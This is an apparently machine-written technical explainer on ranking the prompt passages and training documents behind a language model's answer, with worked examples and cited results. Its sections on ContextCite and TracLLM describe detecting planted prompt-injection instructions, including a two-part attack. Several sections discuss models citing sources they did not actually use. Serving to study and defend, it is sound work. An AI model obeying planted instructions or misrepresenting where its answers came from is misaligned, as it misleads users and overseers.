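# Attribution methods for ranking the sources behind a language model's output

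## What it means to rank the sources of an answer

Source attribution means scoring the texts that a language model's answer may rest on and ranking them by how much each contributed. Some of these texts are in the prompt. A user may paste in a report, or a search system may fetch web pages and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Other texts are in the training data, the large body of text from which the model learned to predict language. Scoring prompt text is called context attribution, and scoring training documents is called training data attribution. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists uses for attribution that range from finding the training data behind an error to paying authors whose work shaped an output.

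The obvious way to find out whether a source mattered is to remove it and see what changes. Removing a passage from the prompt requires running the model once more, and removing a training document requires retraining it. Both take a lot of computation when there are many sources, so one family of methods instead uses signals from inside the model as it produces the answer.

### Inside the model

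A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual number of layers at 12 to more than 100. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation.

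Attention heads and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward networks) update the hidden states within a layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For the current token, each head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. An MLP block works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the final hidden state as a sum of all the components' outputs.

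The model uses that final state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum.

A gradient measures how fast the log-probability would change if some number in the model changed slightly. For prompt passages, methods usually take the gradient with respect to the token vectors. This gives one value per dimension, thousands for each token, and the method has to reduce these to one number. Ferrando and colleagues describe two common ways to do this. One takes the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative and so cannot show whether a token made the answer more or less likely. The other multiplies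 the gradient by the token's vector, dimension by dimension, and adds up the results, so the total can be positive or negative. For training documents, methods take the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

A passage can support an answer without having influenced it. Worledge and colleagues therefore distinguish corroborative from contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support the answer because they contain its words, paraphrase it or imply it. Contributive attribution finds the sources that caused the model to produce it. Only the contributive sources of a given answer depend on which model wrote it.

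The formal definition of contributive attribution covers only training documents, and it compares the model with one trained without the document. In one example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. On one version of the definition, a training document contributed to that answer if the model trained without it would say "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would say "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim in other units. An appendix extends the idea to prompts by comparing the model's answer with the one it gives when the passage is missing.

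*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between corroborative and contributive attribution to context attribution, using the example of a model that misreads a fact in its prompt and states something false. A corroborative method may find nothing because no passage supports the statement, but a contributive method should point to the sentence that the model misread.

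The reverse case, in which a cited document supports the answer but the model didn't get the answer from it, is harder to spot. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, imagine a medical system asked about drug interactions. The model recalls the answer from training and then cites a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but it misleads the reader about where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization and found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment lacked faithfulness.

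Other measurements are much lower. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

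These rates depend a good deal on the details of the test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. An earlier version of the test left the true value in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. The test also covers only cases where the passage and the model's memory disagree. Usually they agree, and then the test cannot show which of the two the model used.

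A low contributive score is also hard to interpret when a passage agrees with what the model already knows. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a question about pandas, a Python library for data analysis. A passage in the prompt correctly states that a certain command works in version 1.x. The model may already know this from training (this is called in-weight knowledge), so removing the passage changes little and the passage scores low. Trinh and colleagues distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge it carries, and they want methods to credit the knowledge too. The low score is defensible as a statement about cause, since the answer would have been the same without the passage. But an irrelevant passage would also score low, and someone looking for evidence to check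 the answer needs to distinguish it from a passage that supports the answer.

In training data, too, the texts that support an answer can differ from those that cause it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) looked for the training texts behind factual statements by a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25, an old keyword-matching formula that doesn't use the model, was better at finding texts that state the fact, while their gradient-based method was better at finding texts that raised the probability of the answer when the model trained on them for one more step. Many of the texts their method ranked highly did state the fact, but others only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common. The gap between support and cause narrowed as models grew and trained on more text.

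### A question with three passages

In an invented example, a model's prompt contains three passages and the question "In which country did the architect of the Harrow Street Library grow up?" The model answers "Norway".

- **Passage A:** "Edith Marlow designed the Harrow Street Library, which opened in 1931."
- **Passage B:** "Edith Marlow grew up in Norway, the daughter of a shipbuilder."
- **Passage C:** "The Harrow Street Library lends 40,000 books a year and closes on Sundays."

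Document A connects the library to Marlow, and document B connects Marlow to Norway. Document C is about the right building but doesn't help answer the question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on HotpotQA, a collection of questions designed to require combining several documents.

A contributive ranking should put A and B above C, assuming the model combined the two facts. A method that responds to words shared with the question may rank C above B, because C, unlike B, repeats the library's name. A method that matches the answer's own words will find them in B but miss A. The model may not even have needed A, because Norway is the only country on the page and a guess would have been correct.

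In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) deliberately wrote training documents much like passage C. These "anti-documents" keep the topic, the name and much of the wording of a true source, but delete or alter the facts that answer the question.

### The steps the methods share

Before ranking sources, you have to choose which span of the answer to explain and what units to rank. The span can be the whole response or a few words. If the model wrote "The architect, Edith Marlow, grew up in Norway", then source A should matter most for the name and source B for the country. The sources can be documents, paragraphs, sentences or single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences in *ContextCite*.

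The method then computes a signal $a_{\ell,i,j}$ for each layer $\ell$, source token $i$ and answer token $j$. The signal might be an attention weight, a quantity made from gradients or a similarity between hidden states. The raw signal is often finer than one score per token. *Inseq* (2023), which presents a toolkit for this kind of analysis, gives the example of a model splitting the word "Explanation" into "Expl" and "anation". Each piece then receives one score for each dimension of its vector. The paper calls combining such scores, or aggregation, "a fundamental but often overlooked step".

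With the array in hand, the score of a source $s$ for an answer span $Y$ is

$$
\text{score}(s) \;=\; N\Big( F_{j \in Y}\; G_{i \in s}\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \, a_{\ell,i,j} \Big)
$$

In the formula, the weights $w_\ell$ first set how much each of the $L$ layers counts, and a weight of zero drops a layer. Then $G$ combines the tokens of the source, $F$ combines the tokens of the answer, and $N$ normalises the result. Sorting the sources by score gives the ranking.

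*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents a method that fits this pattern closely. Its signal is the attention weight, $G$ is a sum and $F$ is an average. The method gives each attention head its own weight, so $w$ has an index for the head as well as the layer, and it learns these weights from experiments that remove sources.

For training documents, $i$ runs over the tokens of a document, and the signal usually comes from influence functions, which compare the gradient for the answer with the gradient for the document. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sums the signal over layers to score each token, then combines the token scores into a document score. Its answers are a single token long, so $F$ is not needed.

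The formula does not specify which signal to use, which layers to rely on, or what $G$ should be. The choice of $G$ can decide the ranking, because a sum favours long passages, while an average penalises a passage that has one useful sentence among filler.

The order of the operations can matter too. Suppose a source and an answer each have two tokens. The first source token scores 1 for the first answer token and 0 for the second, and the second source token scores 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Taking the maximum over source tokens and then averaging over answer tokens gives 1, but averaging first and then taking the maximum gives one half. The order makes no difference if the operations are all sums or averages.

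Normalising scores by dividing them all by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, but dividing each score by the length of its source can. Some methods also normalise before computing the scores. Chang and colleagues scale each text's gradient to length one because texts with unusually large gradients otherwise rank near the top for many unrelated questions.

Whatever one chooses, each source gets a single number, so the output doesn't show when one source is of little use without another.

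### Recall@k

When the true sources of an answer are known, one can check a ranking with recall@k, which measures how well the k highest-ranked sources cover the true ones. Studies calculate recall@k in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Li and colleagues report the share of questions for which at least one valid source appears in the top k. Chang and colleagues do the same with k set to 10. Yu and colleagues use Recall@N. If N training documents state a fact, Recall@N is the share of those documents that appear among the N highest-ranked.

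Suppose a method ranks the three library passages in the order A, C, B, and k is 2. The ranking scores 1 under the any-source definition and one half under the fraction definition. The any-source definition makes sense when the true sources repeat one another, as paraphrases of a single article do, since one of them is enough to show where the fact came from. It gives too much credit when a question needs both A and B.

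A random ranking also scores very differently under the two definitions. If 50 of 1,000 documents are true sources and all 1,000 are ranked at random, the chance that at least one true source lands in the top 10 is about 40%, but the expected fraction of the 50 that lands in the top 50 is only 5%. A recall of 0.4 is therefore about what chance would give under the first definition and eight times that level under the second.

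How a study decides which sources are correct also matters. Yu et al. and Li et al. trained models on invented facts, so a model could only have learned a fact from the documents that state it. Chang et al. used real facts and counted a text as correct if it supports the fact, so their Recall@10 measures corroboration. A training text that made the answer more likely without supporting the fact counts as a miss.

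## Removing passages and measuring the change

Researchers judge fast context scores by how well they match the effects of deleting passages. These tests keep the original answer fixed and compute its probability with a passage removed, which takes one run of the model over the text, called a forward pass.

### The leave-one-out score

The leave-one-out score of a source $s$ is the fall in the answer's log-probability when $s$ alone is missing:

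$$
\text{LOO}(s) \;=\; \log p(Y \mid C) \;-\; \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{s\})
$$

Here $Y$ is the answer and $C$ is the full set of sources. The question stays in the prompt throughout. If $Y$ is a phrase from the middle of a longer response, the preceding part of the response stays too.

Suppose that, with all three library passages in the prompt, the model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.90. Without A this falls to 0.60. Without B it falls to 0.01. Without C it rises to 0.92, because C was a slight distraction. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

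- **A:** ln 0.90 − ln 0.60 = 0.41
- **B:** ln 0.90 − ln 0.01 = 4.50
- **C:** ln 0.90 − ln 0.92 = −0.02

The ranking is B, A, C. Passage A gets a low score because the model can often produce the answer without it. The logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities. If the probability without B were 0.001 instead of 0.01, B's score would rise by 2.3, though the model would rarely output "Norway" in either case.

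Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. Two passages that state the same fact can also both score low, since removing one leaves the other in place. Abbas and colleagues found that the scores only weakly separate claims taken from a passage from claims taken from knowledge stored in the model's weights.

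### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Two tests compare any set of scores with real deletions. The top-k drop removes the $k$ highest-ranked sources together, a set $T_k$, and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls:

$$
\text{drop}_k \;=\; \log p(Y \mid C) \;-\; \log p(Y \mid C \setminus T_k)
$$

A larger drop means that the method found sources that mattered more. Suppose a word-matching method gives A a score of 4, C a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Its top-1 drop, from removing A, is 0.41. The leave-one-out ranking removes B instead, and its drop is 4.50. No method can have a larger drop than leave-one-out at $k=1$, because leave-one-out ranks sources by the drop from removing each one alone.

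For $k=2$, the word-matching method removes A and C. If the model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.64 with B alone, the drop is 0.34. The leave-one-out method removes B and A. If the probability of "Norway" with C alone is 0.03, the drop is 3.40, which is less than the 4.50 from removing only B. A makes "Norway" less likely once B is gone, perhaps because Edith Marlow sounds like an English name.

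The second test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), covers all the sources and not only those at the top. It keeps random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the sources and measures the answer's probability with each. It then adds up the scores of the sources in each subset, and asks whether the sums put the subsets in the same order as the probabilities do:

$$
\text{LDS} \;=\; \rho\Big( \big\{ p(Y \mid S_i) \big\}_{i=1}^{m},\; \Big\{ \sum_{s \in S_i} \text{score}(s) \Big\}_{i=1}^{m} \Big)
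$$

The symbol $\rho$ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (m(m^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks. A real prompt has far too many subsets to try, but three passages have only eight:

| Passages kept | Probability of "Norway" | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Sum of word-matching scores |
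|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.92 | 4.91 | 5 |
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 4.89 | 7 |
| B | 0.64 | 4.50 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.60 | 4.48 | 3 |
| none | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.03 | −0.02 | 2 |
| A | 0.02 | 0.41 | 4 |
| A, C | 0.01 | 0.39 | 6 |

The leave-one-out sums order the first four rows correctly but rank the two rows with A but not B too high. Four subsets are off by two ranks, so $\sum d_i^2 = 16$ and the LDS is 0.81. For the word-matching scores, $\sum d_i^2 = 76$ and the LDS is 0.10. No set of three scores could give an LDS of 1 here, because A makes the answer more likely when B is present and less likely when B is absent.

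### ContextCite fits a weighted sum

Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave context attribution its current definition in 2024. They also proposed the top-k drop as a test and borrowed the LDS from research on training data. Their own method, ContextCite, removes many sources at a time:

1. Keep or drop each source at random, with probability one half. The result is a mask $v$, a list of ones and zeros.
2. Delete the dropped sources and compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original statement in one forward pass.
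3. Convert the probability $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, while a weighted sum can take any value, and so can a logit. A probability of 0.90 becomes 2.20 and 0.01 becomes −4.60.
4. Repeat this for $n$ masks, then find the weighted sum that best predicts the logits from the masks.
5. Use the weight of each source as its score.

The weighted sum is called a linear surrogate because it stands in for the model. ContextCite fits it with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero:

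$$
\min_{w,\,b}\;\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\text{logit}\,f(v_i) - b - w\cdot v_i\big)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j}|w_j|
$$

The constant $b$ is the predicted logit with no sources at all, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the library question, fitting all eight subsets without a penalty gives weights of 0.46 for A, 5.19 for B and −0.35 for C. The ranking and the LDS are the same as for leave-one-out. But a leave-one-out score measures the effect of deleting one source from the full prompt, while a surrogate weight averages a source's effect over prompts with about half of the sources missing. Passage A raises the logit by about 1.8 when B is present and lowers it by about 0.9 when B is absent, and its weight of 0.46 is the average of these two effects.

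LASSO suits the task because most statements depend on only a few sources. When $k$ of $d$ sources matter, the number of masks needed grows roughly as $k \log d$, so a much longer prompt needs only slightly more masks. In one example, the method used 32 masks for a prompt of 98 sentences.

The original ContextCite experiments used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on question answering and news summaries. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat scores from attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also found prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model's answer. It ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 85% of one set of about 20 attacks and 90% of another set of about the same size.

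The method has trouble with statements that follow from earlier ones. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the first sentence stays in place during the test, so deleting the passage with the birth date may have little effect on how likely the model is to state the age. The surrogate also predicted less well when the sources were single words, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few masks and computing the LDS on them to check whether the scores for a particular answer are reliable.

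Newer methods have done better with few passes. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the random masks with CAMAB, which chooses each mask based on the results so far. CAMAB estimates each sentence's weight and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws a plausible set of weights, keeps the sentences whose drawn weight is positive, runs the model and updates the estimates.

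With 40 passes on Llama-3.1-8B, CAMAB's top-1 drop was 0.52 on HotpotQA and 0.60 on TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. ContextCite's was 0.43 on both. These drops are averages per token of the answer, so they aren't comparable with the library figures. ContextCite fitted logits, while CAMAB fitted the log-probability that the test measures, which may explain part of the gap. Pan and colleagues expect random masks to do as well as CAMAB, and perhaps better, when the number of passes doesn't matter.

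### AttriBoT makes leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out needs $n+1$ forward passes for $n$ sources, one with the full prompt and one for each removal. The articles in TyDi QA average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combined four ways to reduce this computation and used them to explain the output of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

For each token, attention uses a key vector, which helps set the token's weight, and a value vector, which carries its information. Both depend only on the token and the text before it. Removing the fifth passage therefore leaves the keys and values for the first four unchanged, so the program can cache and reuse them. This halves the computation in theory, and it made the calculation 1.6 times as fast in practice, with no change to the scores beyond rounding errors.

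One method scores whole paragraphs first, by removing each in turn. It then keeps only the few with the highest scores and removes their sentences one at a time. If a prompt has 50 sentences in ten equal paragraphs and the method keeps two paragraphs, it needs ten passes over nearly the whole prompt and ten over a short one, instead of 50 long ones. This reduces computation by a factor of about 4.5. The method works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on HotpotQA the correlation between the two was 0.97.

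A smaller proxy model from the same family computes the probabilities for the large model's answer. Attribution scores from an 8-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.88. Proxies from other families did somewhat worse.

**Pruning** uses the proxy to discard low-scoring sources, and the large model scores the rest. Liu and colleagues counted a source as important if its score under the large model was a statistical outlier, and measured recall as the share of important sources that the proxy kept. Recall was 90% when the proxy kept half of the sentences, and 85% when the 8-billion-parameter proxy kept only the top ten in prompts averaging 41 sentences.

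The recall figures are more informative about rankings than the correlations are, since a few sentences with very large scores can produce a high correlation by themselves. Together, the tricks made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. At that speed, agreement with the evidence that human annotators had marked in HotpotQA fell by only about 10%. AttriBoT still has the faults of the score it approximates, and Liu and colleagues strongly advise removing duplicate passages first.

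*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also works from coarse units down to phrases and words. The method fits a linear surrogate, as ContextCite does, but removes only a few units at a time, so the weights describe how small changes to the full prompt affect the output. For commercial models that return text without probabilities, it can have the model write a new answer after each removal and measure how similar that answer is to the original.

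### TracLLM searches long prompts

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, look for the $K$ passages that contributed most by repeatedly dividing the prompt. With 200 passages and $K=5$, the search goes as follows:

1. Divide the passages into eight groups of 25 and give each group a score.
2. Keep the five best groups and discard the rest.
3. Split each remaining group in half and score the new groups.
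4. Repeat until each of the five best groups is a single passage, which takes six rounds of scoring.

The group scores come mainly from Shapley values, an idea from game theory. The method adds the groups to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and records how much each one raises the answer's probability. A group's Shapley value is its average gain over all orders. The method can therefore credit a passage that helps only when combined with another, as long as the search hasn't already discarded the other one.

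Averaging can still give such a passage a low score. In the library example, adding A raises the probability of "Norway" by about 0.3 if B is already present and lowers it by 0.02 if B is absent. A's average effect over the six possible orders is 0.14. TracLLM instead averages only the largest fifth of the gains, which here gives 0.30. It also scores each passage by leave-one-out and by how probable the answer is with that passage alone, then takes the highest of the three scores.

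Wang and colleagues tested the search by planting the same malicious instruction five times in long documents and asking each method for five passages of 100 words. Precision is the share of those five that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all passages with planted text that the method found. The results for documents from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, were:

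| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction left four others. TracLLM was no more accurate than Shapley values with 20 orders but was more than four times as fast. The test was easy in one respect, because each copy of the instruction was enough to mislead the model. Trying each passage on its own therefore worked just as well and took four seconds, as the last row shows.

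A harder version split the attack between two texts, one stating Bob's favourite phrase and the other telling the model to output it. Trying each passage alone found only 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%. The two library passages that lead to "Norway" are closer to this case.

### The cost in forward passes

The table below gives rough costs for an invented prompt with 200 sentences in 40 paragraphs.

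| Method | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 201 |
| AttriBoT, paragraphs first, keeping five | about 67 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256, chosen by the user |
| CAMAB | 20 to 60 in the main tests |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | about 4,000 |
| TracLLM, Shapley part only, 20 orders | about 1,160 |

The passes differ in how much computation they need. ContextCite's passes read only half of the prompt on average and can run in parallel, and one set of them serves every statement in the response. CAMAB's passes must run one after another because each result is used to choose the next mask. With a proxy, most of AttriBoT's passes run on a much smaller model. Using few passes can reduce accuracy. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), for instance, recommends leave-one-out when computation is scarce but finds Shapley values more accurate.

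All of these methods take far more computation than reading signals from a single pass. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces sources through long conversations with AI agents, counts 64 passes for each use of ContextCite and one for attention scores. The attention method of Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry falls in between because it removes passages only while learning its weights.

The compute needed for leave-one-out may not have to grow with the length of the prompt. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives each passage a masking level from 0, fully visible to the attention heads, to 1, fully masked. The answer's log-probability is then a smooth function of all the levels. Its gradient at zero predicts the effect of masking each passage slightly, but masking one fully can have a quite different effect, so the method also estimates the curvature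 and higher-order terms. It does this by changing many levels at once in random directions.

If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, which the paper calls stability, the number of evaluations needed for a maximum error of about $\varepsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass because it also computes gradients and higher derivatives. The only test so far used a model with 1 billion parameters and a prompt of 12 passages, one of which held the answer. The terms shrank over the four orders measured, but Liaw and colleagues note that for a prompt this short, removing each passage in turn may be faster.

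## Gradient scores for passages in the prompt

Gradients estimate what deletion tests measure directly, but with less computation. A program runs the model once on the prompt and the answer, stores the intermediate values, and then works backwards from the answer's log-probability. At each layer, it uses the chain rule to turn the gradient for the layer's output vectors into the gradient for its input vectors. A single backward pass produces a gradient for every token in the prompt, however many passages the prompt contains.

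The backward pass can take less time than the forward pass when it skips the gradients for the model's parameters. In one example in *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069. Memory is more of a problem for long prompts, because the program has to store values for every layer.

One backward pass can compute the gradients for a whole answer, because the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Scoring each answer token separately takes one backward pass per token. Many studies explain just one answer token, and use its logit instead of its log-probability. This logit is the raw number the model computes for a token before converting the numbers for its whole vocabulary into probabilities. It is different from the logit that ContextCite fits, which is calculated from a probability.

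### From a gradient to a token score

Let $f$ be the quantity to explain, $x_i$ the vector of prompt token $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_i$. The two simplest token scores are:

$$
\text{gradient norm}_i = \lVert g_i \rVert, \qquad \text{input} \times \text{gradient}_i = x_i \cdot g_i = \sum_d x_{i,d}\, g_{i,d}
$$

The gradient norm measures sensitivity. If you can move a token's vector a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ in any direction, the most you can raise $f$ is about $\varepsilon \lVert g_i \rVert$. Input times gradient estimates how much $f$ would fall if zeros replaced the token's vector. The two can disagree completely, as they do for these invented tokens with two-dimensional vectors:

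| Token | Vector | Gradient | Gradient norm | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, −1) | (0.5, 3) | 3.04 | −2.0 |
| Q | (3, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 3.5 |

The gradient norm ranks P first. Input times gradient ranks Q first and treats P as evidence against the answer.

Some studies use the name "input times gradient" for a third score. They multiply the two vectors dimension by dimension and take the length of the result instead of its sum. This gives 3.16 for P and 3.04 for Q, so P ranks first again, and the scores can no longer be negative. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues use this version as a baseline.

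Their own scores are gradient norms, but for different choices of $f$. The model's prediction depends on its final hidden state $y$, and each score measures how far a small change to a prompt token can move $y$ in a chosen direction $v$:

$$
\text{influence}_i = \Big\lVert v^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \Big\rVert
$$

If $v$ is the direction that raises the logit of the answer token, the score is the ordinary gradient norm, which the paper calls Semantic Scope. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. Moving $y$ that way lengthens it, which makes the model more confident in what it already predicts. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small move changes the whole probability distribution most. Each score needs one backward pass.

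### A first-order estimate of an ablation

The same calculation works at any layer. Let $h_i$ be the hidden state of token $i$ at some inner layer, and let $\bar h$ be a neutral replacement, such as the average hidden state over many prompts. Replacing $h_i$ with $\bar h$ is an ablation, and its effect is $f(h_i) - f(\bar h)$. Measuring this takes a forward pass for every token. A Taylor expansion around the actual hidden state avoids that:

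$$
f(\bar h) = f(h_i) + g_i \cdot (\bar h - h_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} (\bar h - h_i)^\top H_i\, (\bar h - h_i) + \dots
$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient at $h_i$ and $H_i$ holds the second derivatives, which describe curvature. Dropping everything after the linear term and rearranging gives

$$
f(h_i) - f(\bar h) \;\approx\; g_i \cdot (h_i - \bar h)
$$

When $\bar h = 0$, this estimate is gradient times activation, which at the model's input layer is input times gradient. The estimate for a passage is the sum of the estimates for its tokens, because the linear term contains no products between tokens.

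Ablating a passage at an inner layer differs from deleting it from the prompt. By the middle of the model, attention heads may have copied information from the passage to later tokens, and replacing the passage's hidden states leaves those copies in place.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) uses this estimate to rank directions in the hidden states instead of tokens. There are typically about two million directions, so testing each with its own forward pass would take far too much computation. For a direction $d$ of length one, the score is $(g \cdot d)\,((h - \bar h) \cdot d)$, averaged over the tokens of the prompt.

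They also explain why multiplying the gradient by the activation matters. A large gradient means that a direction could strongly affect the answer if it were active, but the product is large only if the direction is active in this prompt. The product is therefore the better estimate of what caused the answer. For the same reason, they recommend explaining answers that the model wrote itself.

### When the estimate fails

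The linear estimate fails when the model is saturated. Suppose the answer's probability is $1/(1+e^{-h})$, and a passage raises $h$ from 0 to 6. Removing the passage would lower the probability from 0.998 to 0.500, and leave-one-out would measure this fall correctly. But the curve is almost flat at $h = 6$, with a gradient of 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the fall is only 0.0025 × 6 = 0.015.

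Log-probabilities also flatten out when the model is confident. The gradient of an answer token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, which is 0.001 if the model gives the token a probability of 0.999. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) gives a similar reason for explaining logits instead of probabilities. The drawback of using an answer's logit is that it can miss passages that make the answer more likely by making its rivals less likely. For example, if a passage about the architect of the Harrow Street Library ruled out Sweden, it could lower the logit of "Sweden" and leave that of "Norway" unchanged, so the passage would get no credit for the answer "Norway".

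Curvature causes errors even where the gradient is large. For $f(h) = h^2$ at $h = 3$, the gradient is 6. Lowering $h$ to 2 reduces $f$ by 5, but the linear estimate is 6. Lowering $h$ to 0 reduces $f$ by 9, but the estimate is 18. Tripling the size of the change multiplied the error by nine. Deleting a passage is a large change, so there is little reason to expect a linear estimate to get the size of the effect right, though it may still rank passages correctly.

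### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with an average of gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline input $x'$, usually all zeros, and runs in a straight line to the real input $x$. The score of token $i$ is

$$
\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha
$$

All tokens move along the path together. By the chain rule, the rate at which $f$ changes along the path is the sum of the terms inside these integrals, so the scores add up to the total change:

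$$
\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')
$$

This property is called completeness, and it fixes both examples above. For the saturated curve, the path from 0 to 6 crosses the steep part, so the score is the true change of 0.498. For $h^2$, the score is 9.

In practice, a program averages the gradient at perhaps 20 points, which takes about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient. The scores also depend on the baseline. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applied integrated gradients separately to the attention and MLP blocks of BERT, an older model that processes text but doesn't generate answers, and compared the combined scores with scores for the whole layer. The attention block's baseline largely determined how closely the two sets of scores matched, while the MLP block's baseline had little effect.

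In language models, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros can assign too much influence to the earliest tokens. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues compared scores for a sentence in which Llama-3.2 predicts that a person is a "liberal". The word "Columbia" stood out when they used the gradient norm, but not when they used integrated gradients, because the earliest tokens scored so high.

They traced this to the start of the path. At $\alpha = 0.01$, when the input is almost all zeros, the gradients were large enough to dominate the average, and they fell off roughly exponentially with distance from the start of the prompt. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

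Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues attribute the pile-up to attention sinks. An attention head's weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is useful to it. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first tokens of the prompt, almost regardless of what those tokens are. A nearly blank input has little content to attend to, so this pattern dominates. If the first tokens belong to a retrieved passage, the passage could rank higher because of its position. Often they belong to a system prompt or a start marker, which one can leave out of the ranking.

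### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the answer's logit and divides it among the parts of the model that produced it, one layer at a time, until it reaches the prompt tokens. Each share is called relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, state the conservation rule: at every layer, the relevance of all tokens should add up to the logit,

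$$
\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = \text{logit}
$$

This leaves out the model's bias terms, constants that absorb some relevance. In a linear step, where $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$
R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j
$$

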